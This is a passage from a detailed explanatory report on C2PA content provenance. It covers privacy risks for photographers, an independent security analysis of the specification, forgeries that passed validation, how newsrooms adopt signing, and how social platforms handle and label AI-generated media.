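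The division has advantages for Apple. The company pays for the special sensor and the servers, and in return gets a feature that helps sell its most expensive phones. Making the proof visible on Android phones would help the public more than it would help Apple.

### Photographers with reason not to sign

A photographer who documents government abuses may need to prove that a picture is real while hiding who took it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by an American non-profit researched between October 2023 and June 2025, explains how provenance records can make this difficult. These records may include the precise location where the picture was taken, the time, the equipment and details about the creator. C2PA lets people remove some of this information and asks makers to let them opt in. But some types of assertion in the records cannot be removed, and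 the review warns that products may not follow C2PA's privacy guidance.

In its own study of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, C2PA admits that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments might abuse the system. C2PA's users also disagree about what it is for. Some want a creator's identity to stay attached to the work to protect the creator's rights, while others want to stay anonymous. According to the review, leaving the record off can also count against a picture.

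Default settings may cause more exposure than deliberate choices do. In July 2026 WITNESS, where Gregory works, published a study with seven scenarios in which provenance records enable surveillance, profiling or the disclosure of someone's identity. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes the study's launch in Geneva. In one invented scenario, retold in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a woman uses C2PA-enabled production software because her international distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country during installation. The software then attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to stop it is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened. Her identity can be exposed this way without an attacker or broken cryptography.

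Apple's design does better here, because a finished reference image identifies neither the photographer nor the phone. Apple's post says that an outside observer cannot tell whether any two reference images came from the same device. Schneier's summary says the system can verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone, which one of his readers pointed out contradicts Apple's post. Investigators lose something, since a series of pictures from one camera is often more convincing than a single picture. But a photographer in hiding gains more, because tracing one picture to her doesn't expose the others.

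The protection covers only the finished image. The negative has the signature of a particular sensor, and another commenter on Schneier's post quotes a warning from Apple that a Reference mode photo shared before development may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame. 9to5Mac found similar warnings about sharing all of a photo's data and about some transfers by USB cable. A photographer in a hurry could easily send the wrong version. Apple's private revocation record also still links picture numbers to sensors. A court or a government might try to obtain that record, and could then perhaps match a sensor to a phone and its owner.

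*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) sets a stricter standard with the example of a photographer who wants to stay anonymous but show that she works for an agency such as AFP, Reuters or AP. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify which photographer took the picture, because a government cannot force it to disclose what it doesn't know. Paquin explores ways to give C2PA signers different degrees of privacy, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. Apple's signature doesn't show who employs the photographer, so she would still need her agency to vouch for her when it publishes the picture.

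## What an independent security analysis found in the C2PA specifications

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues published the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They concluded that C2PA doesn't achieve the security goals it claims, and advised against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Nikon forgery came from a fault in one camera, but according to the researchers, a validator can follow the specification correctly and still accept a forged record. Some of the rules that C2PA chose to protect the privacy of photographers and viewers also make forgeries harder to catch.

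### How the researchers tested C2PA

Nine of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The others are Krawetz, the critic who had demonstrated false certificates, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. The researchers were critical of the specification from the start. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, the project's web page, sets out plans for the analysis and already states that the specification contains vulnerabilities. But the group also promised to propose repairs, and it had done similar analyses of the TLS protocol, which protects web connections, and of two standards for logging in.

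The full paper covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. The researchers' summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4, which C2PA released in January and April 2026.

Nobody had previously applied formal analysis to C2PA's core protocols. In formal analysis, researchers model mathematically who sends what, which parts each party signs and what each party checks. They assume an attacker who can read, withhold and replace anything in transit but cannot break the cryptography. A program, here the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, then takes what one party has seen and works out every essentially different course of events that could have led to it.

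If a validator accepts a photograph with a timestamp of noon on Tuesday, a sound protocol guarantees that the camera received the same timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that under the C2PA specifications, the two can end up with different timestamps. A result like this applies to any product that does no more than the specifications require. The analysis doesn't cover faults outside the specifications, so it would not have found the one in Nikon's camera.

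The researchers identified only two security claims in the specifications. "Claim integrity" means that a conforming validator can detect tampering with the manifest. "Weak file integrity" means that it can detect changes to the file, except in regions that the manifest excludes from the hash. They added three goals that they consider essential for any such system:

- Timestamp agreement: the camera or program that signs and the validator that checks should agree on the timestamp.
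- Validator consistency: conforming validators with the same version of the specification and the same trust lists should agree on whether a record is valid.
- Strong file integrity: a validator should detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

C2PA never promised the last three goals, but the researchers say it also misses the two it did promise, mainly because of how it handles revoked certificates. A validator that doesn't check for revocation will accept anything signed with a stolen key, and then all five goals fail.

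### Timestamps that somebody can replace

A camera signs its claim, and a timestamp service then signs that signature together with the time. The camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp, which didn't exist yet, so somebody can replace the timestamp and every signature will still be intact. The researchers altered the timestamp of a sample picture, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the altered date without a warning that it might not be original. They also found that conforming validators may accept conflicting timestamps as valid.

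An honest timestamp service signs only the current time, so any replacement timestamp it issues would normally be later than the original. An attacker could use one to make an old picture look recent, which is a common trick, but not to backdate a new picture. If the camera also recorded its own capture time in the signed part of the manifest, that time stays protected, and a careful checker might notice that the two times differ.

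Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting timestamped assertions inside the signed material, so that nobody can change them without breaking the signature. Apple's Reference Image does something similar, with the sensor signing a time token together with the pixels. However, an offline camera cannot sign a timestamp that it hasn't received. C2PA gave up some security for convenience in the field by letting programs add timestamps later, and the researchers' proposal might recover at least some of that security.

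### Privacy and the optional revocation check

A validator can check whether a certificate has been revoked by querying its issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The issuer can then see which certificate somebody is checking, when, and from what internet address. If a camera always uses the same certificate, this reveals that somebody is looking at that camera's pictures. A Pixel uses a new certificate for each picture, so the query would identify the particular picture.

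C2PA made the check optional because of such privacy concerns. It has considered surveillance more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment*, a table of possible harms, includes people having to accept technology or surveillance to take part in society.

With a certificate revocation list, the validator downloads the issuer's full list of revoked certificates, so the issuer never learns which certificate the validator was checking. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the specifications expressly forbid these lists, even though the lists protect privacy much better than OCSP does. The researchers want C2PA to require revocation checks and to permit methods that preserve privacy.

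Web browsers can use a list to block compromised certificates quickly. In October 2026 a security researcher reported that private keys for eight certificates belonging to the certification authority eMudhra had been compromised. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Google sent Chrome an updated blocking list, which protected users immediately without a browser update or restart. C2PA had no comparable list to stop the forged Nikon pictures.

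C2PA partly addresses this in a September 2025 paper on common criticisms, which recommends that the signing program request the certificate's status from the issuer and store the reply in the manifest. People who view the picture later then don't have to contact anyone. The stored reply is good evidence that the certificate was in order at signing, but it cannot reveal a problem discovered later. When the Nikon camera signed its forgeries, the issuer would have replied, correctly, that the certificate was good. A program can later add a newer status to the manifest, but a forger has no reason to run such a program.

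One drawback of revocation lists is that a list for photographs would keep growing. A browser can drop a revoked website certificate once it expires, but a timestamped photograph stays valid long after its certificate has expired. A single compromised phone that uses one certificate per picture might add thousands of entries. Apple stores revocation lists on viewers' devices, which suggests that the problem is manageable, at least for a company that makes both the camera and the viewing software. The fault is therefore in C2PA's present rules, which C2PA could change without giving up signed provenance.

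Making the OCSP check optional may also protect less privacy than it appears to, because an OCSP query reveals little compared with what verification tools already reveal. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the full UMBC study with WITNESS's work on surveillance. The UMBC study found that websites that check uploaded pictures receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a tool that checked files on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session, which could reveal when an investigator was examining a picture and for how long.

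Photographers are also exposed. McCollum notes that even when a phone uses a separate certificate for each picture, the manifests can contain enough consistent detail, such as the versions of editing tools and the order of edits, to link pictures to one device.

### When approved validators disagree

Validators can legitimately return different results, for instance when their users trust different issuers. The researchers' consistency goal excludes such cases by comparing only validators with the same lists and the same version of the specification. The researchers still found conforming tools that gave contradictory results, as two did for the Nikon forgery, and users could get conflicting answers about whether a picture was AI-generated.

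Golaszewski and colleagues blame inconsistent validation results on missing information, such as a version number, on rules that leave validators too much freedom, and on a certification process that doesn't include source code review. C2PA's rules change between versions, so without a version number a validator may have to guess which rules apply. C2PA regards flexibility as a design goal and wants devices with limited resources to be able to implement only part of the specification. That is sensible for a small camera but much less so for a validator, because people use validators to get an answer. The researchers want C2PA to require that those answers be consistent. This demand conflicts less with privacy than their others do, and C2PA could probably make progress on it with a shared set of test files.

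### Parts of the file that the signature doesn't cover

When a manifest is inside an image file, its hash of the file cannot cover the manifest itself, because writing the hash into the file would change the file and therefore the hash. C2PA therefore lets the signer list "exclusion ranges", parts of the file that the hash skips. According to *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026), the hash also has to skip the checksums in PNG files, because a program has to correct them after it inserts the manifest.

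Exclusions also serve privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's GPS location in an exclusion range, so its owner can delete the location before posting the picture without invalidating the signature. But anyone else can change the location just as easily. The researchers gave a Pixel photograph a false location, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed it without detecting the change. A false location can mislead people as badly as a false picture if the photograph is supposed to show damage in a particular town.

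The validator made this worse by showing an unsigned location in its report on a signed picture. A clear warning beside the location would have helped. Golaszewski and colleagues want signatures to cover the entire file, including ordinary metadata, with additional signatures to handle redaction. People could then still remove a location, but a false one would be detectable. C2PA's existing method of removing a signed assertion requires software that supports C2PA, while many ordinary photo apps can delete GPS data.

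In October 2026 Buchanan, a security researcher, showed that a dishonest signer can use exclusions to change more than a location. He published a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August. It had a valid signature and a trusted timestamp, which the timestamp service had correctly issued hours before the draw. He had altered the numbers after the draw, crudely, so that nobody would mistake the picture for a real ticket, and none of the checking tools he could find reported anything unusual.

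The forgery is consistent with C2PA's claim of weak file integrity, which doesn't cover excluded regions. That claim is of little use if the signer can decide what to exclude. Buchanan says Krawetz listed large exclusion ranges among C2PA's flaws in June 2025, more than a year before the lottery ticket.

Buchanan originally planned to recommend abolishing exclusions, but realised that some file formats need them. He now proposes that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce those limits. This is more precise than demanding protection for the entire file, which no signature inside the file can strictly provide, and it allows the researchers' separate signatures on sensitive details.

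### A record that expired within a year

One image in the study comes from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections. It passed validation in January 2025, but a year later the unchanged file failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect. Golaszewski and colleagues say that some signed media become unverifiable within months, partly because certificates expire. A proof that lasts a year does not cover the periods for which American rules require people to keep election records (22 months), some financial records (25 months) and records of political advertisements (two years).

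Certificates expire so that a thief cannot use a stolen key forever. A website can get a new certificate, but nobody routinely re-signs old pictures. C2PA's remedy is to add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires, and an archive can add more in later years. If the certificate's status is stored too, this matches what European rules for electronic signatures recognise as long-term archival protection.

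The Arizona failure therefore points mainly to a deployment problem. Either somebody didn't use the available protection or the tools didn't handle it correctly, and neither possibility shows that signed records must expire in a year. C2PA still bears some responsibility, because an election office can easily miss an optional step with a deadline. The protection also depends on the timestamps that the researchers replaced.

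McCollum points out that expiry could have a benefit, because nobody can build a reliable automated profile of a photographer from many years of signed pictures if the records stop validating. The benefit is probably small, since the metadata remains readable after the signature fails and somebody tracking a photographer may not need proof that would satisfy a court.

### What the conformance programme certifies

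C2PA's main safeguard against badly made products is its conformance programme, which it calls "risk-based, transparent and unbiased". Makers of signing products and validators can apply, as can certification authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet the requirements, and C2PA adds approved products to a public list. C2PA says the programme guarantees interoperability, but some conforming validators disagree about the same picture.

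Much of the evidence about a signing product comes from the applicant's own description. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants fill in a template describing the product, the systems it relies on, how it creates and stores keys, and how it resists misuse. An approved product receives an assurance level, which indicates how confident others can be that the claims it signs reflect its intended behaviour. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible than Level 2, which requires stricter controls, including hardware-protected key storage and "dynamic" security evidence.

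Static evidence concerns the product's design, and dynamic evidence concerns its state when an authority issues its certificate. C2PA says the authority records the level in the certificate, so people who rely on a picture can take it into account.

Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on self-reporting, that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. C2PA's account partly supports the last objection, because the security requirements it describes in detail are for "Generator Products", which do the signing.

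The criticism about self-reporting is a little harsh on Level 2, since a Pixel has to supply signed evidence about its own condition before it gets a certificate. C2PA also says the programme allows third-party testing, but doesn't say that anyone has to do it. The researchers want independent security audits for certified products, but manufacturers have little reason to volunteer because they would spend money and time on audits that mostly benefit viewers.

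An audit of the camera app alone might not be enough, because somebody who takes over a phone's operating system can use its signing keys even without being able to copy them. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August, includes an AI-generated picture that passed validation as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app, which holds Level 2. YouTube also described one of Buchanan's forged videos as captured with a camera. The description disappeared on the day he published, and he presumes Google removed it by hand.

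Buchanan says he informed the relevant parties at least 90 days in advance, and he thinks nobody can realistically patch the problem on Android. That may be too pessimistic for future phones, but it is a serious objection for phones already in use. C2PA cannot fix the problem by rewriting its specification, because the weakness is in the phone's security. Better revocation would at least let Google withdraw certificates from phones it knew to be compromised.

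### What C2PA has accepted so far

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. Both appeared before the study, so the researchers must have shared their work early. Neither their summary nor C2PA's announcement of version 2.3 identifies the suggestions, though the announcement mentions changes to data validation and tamper detection. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and, according to the researchers, addressed none of their concerns. Buchanan was still citing version 2.4 in October, when his lottery ticket passed validation.

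C2PA doesn't appear to have published a reply to the study, and Google doesn't appear to have published one to Buchanan's forgeries. The closest thing to a defence is a paper from September 2025, seven months before the study, in which C2PA argues that its type of certificate has been established practice in digital security for over 30 years. The researchers agree that the underlying cryptography is "battle tested" but object to how C2PA has combined the parts. The two sides therefore disagree less about signatures than about how much a validator should have to check and who should test it.

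In the same paper, C2PA says it had not requested any independent review of its specifications. It knew of two published reviews, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the NSA and its partners. Given the companies on its steering committee, C2PA could presumably afford to commission an independent review.

Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising and think it could become widely useful. They want the repairs made before lawmakers rely on it. That leaves little time, because California's requirements for makers of capture devices begin in 2028.

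## Why so few news pictures carry a signed record

Stricter validators would make little difference to most readers of news, because the pictures on news websites almost never have a manifest to check. IPTC has tracked this since May 2026 with Metawatch, a program that visits news sites around the world and examines their picture files. On 1 July, Metawatch found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 pictures, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). In the latest count, from 1 November, the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 pictures, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026).

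### What Metawatch counts

According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the program takes up to 20 recent articles from each site once a month and downloads the lead image from each. It skips pictures further down the article and thumbnails for related stories, because collecting them would often bring in advertisements, placeholders or parts of the page design. Lead images are the most likely to have come from an agency with their credits intact, so publishers probably do better on this sample than they would across all their pictures.

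The July figure looks worse when you see who signed the pictures. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. The six from OpenAI presumably came from its image generator. The four from IPTC were on its own website, which is in the crawl although IPTC publishes standards rather than news. No certificate belonged to a camera maker or a newsroom. A newsroom's name could still be in an identity assertion, which Metawatch doesn't yet read. The other sites with signed pictures included Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, Le Pays in Chad and The Kathmandu Post, but not the BBC or any other large broadcaster that has promoted C2PA.

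Thirteen of the 15 manifests passed validation. Of the two that failed, one belonged to a picture that had changed after signing, and the other had an expired certificate. In November, Metawatch again found four signed pictures on IPTC's site, and this time all four failed, for a reason it lists only as "other". IPTC runs the list of verified news publishers, so if it has trouble keeping its own pictures valid, a local newspaper is unlikely to do better.

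Metawatch misses some of newsrooms' work because it doesn't examine video or count records that a page only links to. Its results also don't show whether a publisher never added a record to a picture or a later system removed it. In either case, a reader who saves the picture from the news site gets no record with it.

### How much a missing record changes the odds

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reader can learn from a missing record. Let *c* be the share of genuine photographs that have a signed record, and assume that no fakes do. A genuine photograph then lacks a record with probability 1 − *c*, so by Bayes' rule a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − *c*).

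Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a picture has a 10% chance of being fake, which is odds of 1 to 9:

| Share of genuine photographs with a record (*c*) | The odds of a fake are multiplied by | Chance of a fake after finding no record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0022 (Metawatch, July 2026) | 1.002 | 10.02% |
| 0.0054 (Metawatch, November 2026) | 1.005 | 10.05% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53% |

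The measured share is only a rough estimate of *c*. Metawatch counts all lead images on news sites, including graphics and AI pictures, while *c* covers genuine photographs, however they reach a reader. Given who signed the 15 pictures in July, the true share for news photographs was probably below 0.22%.

The assumption that no fakes carry a record is also too simple, since AI generators sign pictures too. If a share *f* of fakes carries a record, the multiplier becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*). When *f* is larger than *c*, a missing record is very slight evidence that the picture is genuine. But someone who wants to deceive people would normally remove a record that discloses AI, so *f* is probably close to zero for deliberate fakes.

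The value of *c* also differs between sources. A broadcaster that signs every photograph on its website can bring *c* close to 1 for those photographs, even if no other publisher signs anything. An unsigned picture on that website would then be suspicious. This reasoning does not apply to copies on social networks, because the networks often drop the manifest.

### Where a newsroom loses the record

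In *Building Trust in the AI Era*, Armstrong (2025) traced what happens to records inside CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster where he works on provenance. A picture there passes through three systems after it leaves the camera. It first goes into the digital asset management system, a searchable archive that staff fetch pictures from. After editing, it moves to the content management system, which publishes the web page. Finally, a content delivery network, a set of servers that hold copies close to readers, resizes the picture and sends it out.

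Armstrong found that Content Credentials frequently lost information or failed verification after passing through the archive or reaching the web. Delivery networks tended to erase them, especially when resizing images. The networks often removed captions and credits too, so the problem isn't limited to signed records.

CBC tried signing at several stages and had trouble at each:

- When CBC tested signing cameras, other tools didn't always recognise the certificates, and the camera maker's own validator couldn't cope once CBC had signed a picture again.
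- An outside company's signing tool for the archive left out the creation date and any disclosure of AI edits, and had problems with overwriting earlier records.
- Adobe's editing programs recorded changes but couldn't sign with a CBC certificate. In some tests, edits made with Adobe's Firefly AI appeared only as "Other edits".

CBC then wrote its own signing tool, which staff operate by hand. For its first signed pictures, CBC put a link in the caption that opens a signed copy in a checking tool. The link bypasses the delivery network, but readers have to click it, and the picture on the page may still have no signed record.

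Other newsrooms have similar problems. Kaptur's *content provenance grows up* (2026) describes a framework that Armstrong and Marianne Fjellhaug of Media Cluster Norway presented in April, and to which more than 20 media organisations contributed. The framework recommends that publishers sign a picture at publication rather than when it enters the archive, so that later steps don't overwrite the signature. This is simpler, but readers have to trust the newsroom about everything that happened before signing, unless the camera's record also survived. The delivery network can still break the signed record if it resizes the picture afterwards.

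The history of ordinary metadata suggests that better cameras won't be enough. IPTC compares its own results with a 2018 study by the company IMATAG, which found no embedded metadata in 80% of editorial images. In September 2026 Metawatch's figure was 89.3%. The two samples differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is little sign of improvement. If publishers' systems treated manifests as they treat other metadata, only about one picture in ten would keep its record even if every camera signed. That would put *c* at roughly 0.1, and a missing record would raise the odds of a fake by only 11%.

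Photographers and agencies have wanted for years to have publishers keep credits and licensing terms, and they have money at stake. Their limited success is discouraging for anyone who hopes publishers will preserve provenance for the public's benefit. But publishers can fix the problem. USA Today had credits on none of its pictures in IMATAG's 2019 update and on 95% of those in a recent Metawatch sample, while The Washington Post went from 31% to none.

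### What signing costs and what a publisher gets

A fake news report gave the BBC a reason to start signing its media. In April 2022, the report used the BBC's logo and blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station in the Donbas that killed 57 people. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC, which runs a broadcasting trade show, that all the BBC could do was "tweet denials".

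Signing has been expensive to introduce. Charlie Halford of BBC Research & Development told Pennington (2025) that making every editing step support C2PA would be "a large cost at the moment". Few editing tools supported it, so broadcasters would have to add it themselves, and every newsroom's systems are different. The BBC has therefore looked for the cheapest route and hopes that suppliers will eventually include signing at no extra charge. That makes sense for the BBC, but suppliers have little reason to hurry if their customers are waiting for them to act.

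Some suppliers have started to add C2PA support. Fotoware, a Norwegian maker of asset management systems, added it in September (blooloop, *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM*, 2026). Video is further behind. The news agency AFP and the software company Dalet expect to finish a trial system for signed news video in the first quarter of 2027 (久遠, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*, 2026). Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialist news editing programs do not, according to the Japanese columnist 小寺 (*ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, 2026). He advises broadcasters to require C2PA support when they buy equipment and to measure how many records survive their workflow. It is probably easiest to add C2PA support when replacing a system as planned, which CBC hopes to do with its new archive and publishing systems.

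France Télévisions has gone further than most. According to IPTC, it has started signing its daily news broadcasts with a certificate on IPTC's list of verified publishers. Finished broadcasts are convenient to sign because the broadcaster can add one signature at the end without first changing every camera and editing program.

To join the list, a publisher proves its identity to IPTC and gets a certificate from an established authority. IPTC makes no claim about whether the publisher's journalism is true. By April 2026 the list had become an official trust list for identity assertions. Publishers still need approved software to sign the manifest itself, so IPTC plans a minimal signing tool that they could use when they publish.

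The main benefit for a publisher is trust. At IPTC's Toronto summit in April, Fjellhaug presented a study of more than 6,000 people in Britain, the United States and Norway. (Kaptur puts the number at roughly 2,000, which may be the figure for each country.) Showing people more provenance information generally increased their trust in the publisher, and the least trusted publishers gained the most. This is a problem for adoption because a large public broadcaster with a good reputation can best afford the engineering but may gain less from it than a publisher that people distrust.

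Readers in such a study see the provenance information, but on most websites the delivery network may have removed it. Much of the value also goes to people the publisher cannot easily charge, such as fact-checkers and rival newsrooms trying to establish where a picture came from.

### Signing in Ukraine and in the British government

Signing is easier to justify when a publisher expects others to impersonate it or to dismiss its real footage as fake. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne Ukraine, has both reasons to sign. In July 2026 it launched a trial version of Content Credentials for photographs on its website, where readers can open a "cr" mark to see who published a picture and how it was changed. It wants audiences to be able to tell its original work from synthetic material during the war. It plans to add audio and video later.

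IPTC reports that Suspilne explained why it signs its media at an industry summit in Tokyo on 13 October. In his account of the summit, 小寺 argues that people once hoped C2PA signatures would help expose fakes, but AI video has become so convincing that the task now is to sign what is real. This matters in a war, where a government accused of an atrocity can claim that the footage is AI-generated. Armstrong uses the common term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that convincing fakes give deniers. A broadcaster can answer such a denial with a signed original, even if most viewers never open the "cr" mark.

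Outsiders paid for much of the project. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, bought two signing cameras and subscriptions to services for transferring and processing photographs. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) reports that Britain's Foreign Office supported the funding. BBC engineers helped, and the certificate company SSL.com supplied free certificates. Two cameras cannot cover a national broadcaster with a network of local channels, so most of its signed pictures presumably get their first signature in the newsroom.

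This help would be hard to repeat everywhere. According to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* (2025), one BBC Media Action programme supports 1,000 media outlets in fragile environments. Many may have as great a need as Suspilne to prove that their footage is real, but no comparable team of developers.

The British government is in a simpler position, because it both pays for signing and benefits directly if people can recognise its announcements. On 6 October 2026 it announced a trial of C2PA records on some of its digital content over the following weeks. It wants the public, journalists and fact-checkers to be able to confirm that material came from an official channel and that nobody has misleadingly altered it. People will still have to judge whether any edits made before signing were misleading, because a signature cannot show that.

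The government suggests checking files with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect, which in April had reported one of the forged Nikon pictures as valid. A journalist may well check a suspicious video, but few people who see it on their phones will. The trial also covers only some government content, so a missing record wouldn't show that an announcement was forged.

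## What social platforms do with provenance data

Most people would see a signed government video in a social media feed, so they would depend on the platform to keep its provenance record and show it. In 2024 TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, and Meta said it would do the same for images. Pinterest made the same promise about images in April 2025. Between October 2025 and March 2026, journalists tested the platforms by posting AI-generated content and checking whether it was labeled.

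### One Sora video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used a clip that reporters made with Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that the file's Content Credentials named Sora and included the phrase "Created using Generative AI", then posted the clip to eight platforms with the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the provenance record, and seven gave viewers no sign that the video was synthetic. YouTube disclosed this only in the description, which viewers have to click to see. It labeled the video "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

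A single clip from one generator can't show how often platforms fail to label AI content. The test was also harsh on some platforms, since Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images and Snapchat doesn't appear to have had any ties to the standard. TikTok and LinkedIn, however, had promised what the Post tested. The finding about stripped records is stronger than the one about labels, because a platform's software normally processes similar files in the same way. If it removed the record from one Sora video, it probably removed it from others.

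A Google spokesperson told the Post that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and the other companies didn't reply.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because they didn't need another company's cooperation.

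Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that the platform ignored the data, but either way the viewer doesn't see it.

In March 2026 Indicator published a second audit, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Google's tools had also become more consistent about attaching C2PA metadata, which may explain some of the improvement.

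Whether a file got a label also depended on the device used to upload it. The author compared the process to a slot machine. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit since.

### Which records each platform reads

IPTC used the March results to infer which metadata each platform reads. OpenAI and Google put the code for AI-generated content inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts the same code in the unsigned IPTC field. A platform that checks only one of these locations will miss content marked only in the other.

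| Platform | C2PA manifest | Unsigned IPTC field | Share labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Reads OpenAI's and Google's | Doesn't read | 67% |
| Pinterest | Reads OpenAI's but not Google's | Reads | 67% |
| YouTube | Reads OpenAI's | Doesn't read | About 50% |
| TikTok | Says it reads them | Doesn't read | About 33% |
| Instagram | Doesn't seem to read | Reads | 14% |

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but they missed different files. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest missed Google's files. If the sample was split about evenly between the three companies, a platform that always recognised files from two of them and never from the third would score 67%. With Google's files alone, LinkedIn would presumably have scored 100% and Pinterest zero, so the percentages depend heavily on which generators the tester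 chose.

Under the same assumption, about 35 of Instagram's 105 images would have come from Meta AI, its parent company's generator. Instagram labelled at most 15, so it probably missed more than half of the Meta AI images.

Pinterest missed Google's files because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification. The code for AI content is the same in both, but Google's manifests store it in a more complex structure that Pinterest's software doesn't analyse. A reader that checks only where OpenAI puts the code will treat Google's file as unmarked, even if the manifest is intact and the signature is valid. Because C2PA keeps releasing new versions, a platform that stopped updating its reader would gradually recognise fewer files.

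IPTC recommends that every generator write the code in both places. This would take little effort and should let Instagram recognise OpenAI's images and LinkedIn recognise Meta's. A malicious user could edit the unsigned field to mark a real photograph as AI-generated. But an unsigned field is good enough for most people who post AI pictures, because they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that the company didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai website. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. His claim seems fair for platforms that only have to read Content Credentials, but it is probably too simple for those that want to keep them intact.

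### Why platforms remove metadata

Platforms were removing metadata long before C2PA existed, partly to protect their users. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that a photograph's metadata may include its precise location and personal information about its creator. Someone selling a bicycle online may not realise that the photo contains the coordinates of their home. Deleting all the metadata is the simplest way to protect them, but it also deletes the provenance record.

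Much of the loss is probably accidental. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform typically decodes it into pixels, makes several sizes and compresses each one into a new file. The new files keep the original's metadata only if the software was programmed to copy it. Many of these systems are older than C2PA's first specification, so they can drop manifests without anyone having decided to.

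Each resized picture needs a new signature, so copying the manifest wouldn't be enough. The platform would need certificates, well-protected keys and enough computing power to sign an enormous number of files. It would also be vouching for its own check of the original, which a cautious legal department might object to.

File size is another concern, because a manifest can contain thumbnails, certificates and the manifests from earlier edits. If a manifest adds 50 kilobytes to a picture, a billion views would require the platform to send an extra 50 terabytes, mostly to people who never open the manifest. The platform could avoid most of this by storing one copy of the manifest and sending viewers only a short label with a link.

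These reasons for deleting metadata don't explain a missing label, because a platform can read the record when the file arrives, save the fact that the content is AI-generated, and then delete the metadata as before. LinkedIn's results suggest that this is practical.

TikTok has tried to make its labels survive stripping by other services. *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (TikTok, 2025) says that labels may disappear when people edit content elsewhere or upload it again, and describes a plan to add an invisible watermark to content from TikTok's own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. Only TikTok can read the watermark, which makes it harder for others to remove. But if the video moves to Instagram, neither Instagram nor an outside researcher can use the watermark.

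TikTok (2024) had earlier promised something more open, saying in May 2024 that it would start attaching Content Credentials that stayed on downloaded content, so that anyone could check them with C2PA's Verify tool. Seventeen months later, the Post's Sora clip lost its provenance record on TikTok. The promise may have covered only AI content made on TikTok, but that distinction doesn't matter to a viewer who downloads a video.

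### What platforms gain from labels

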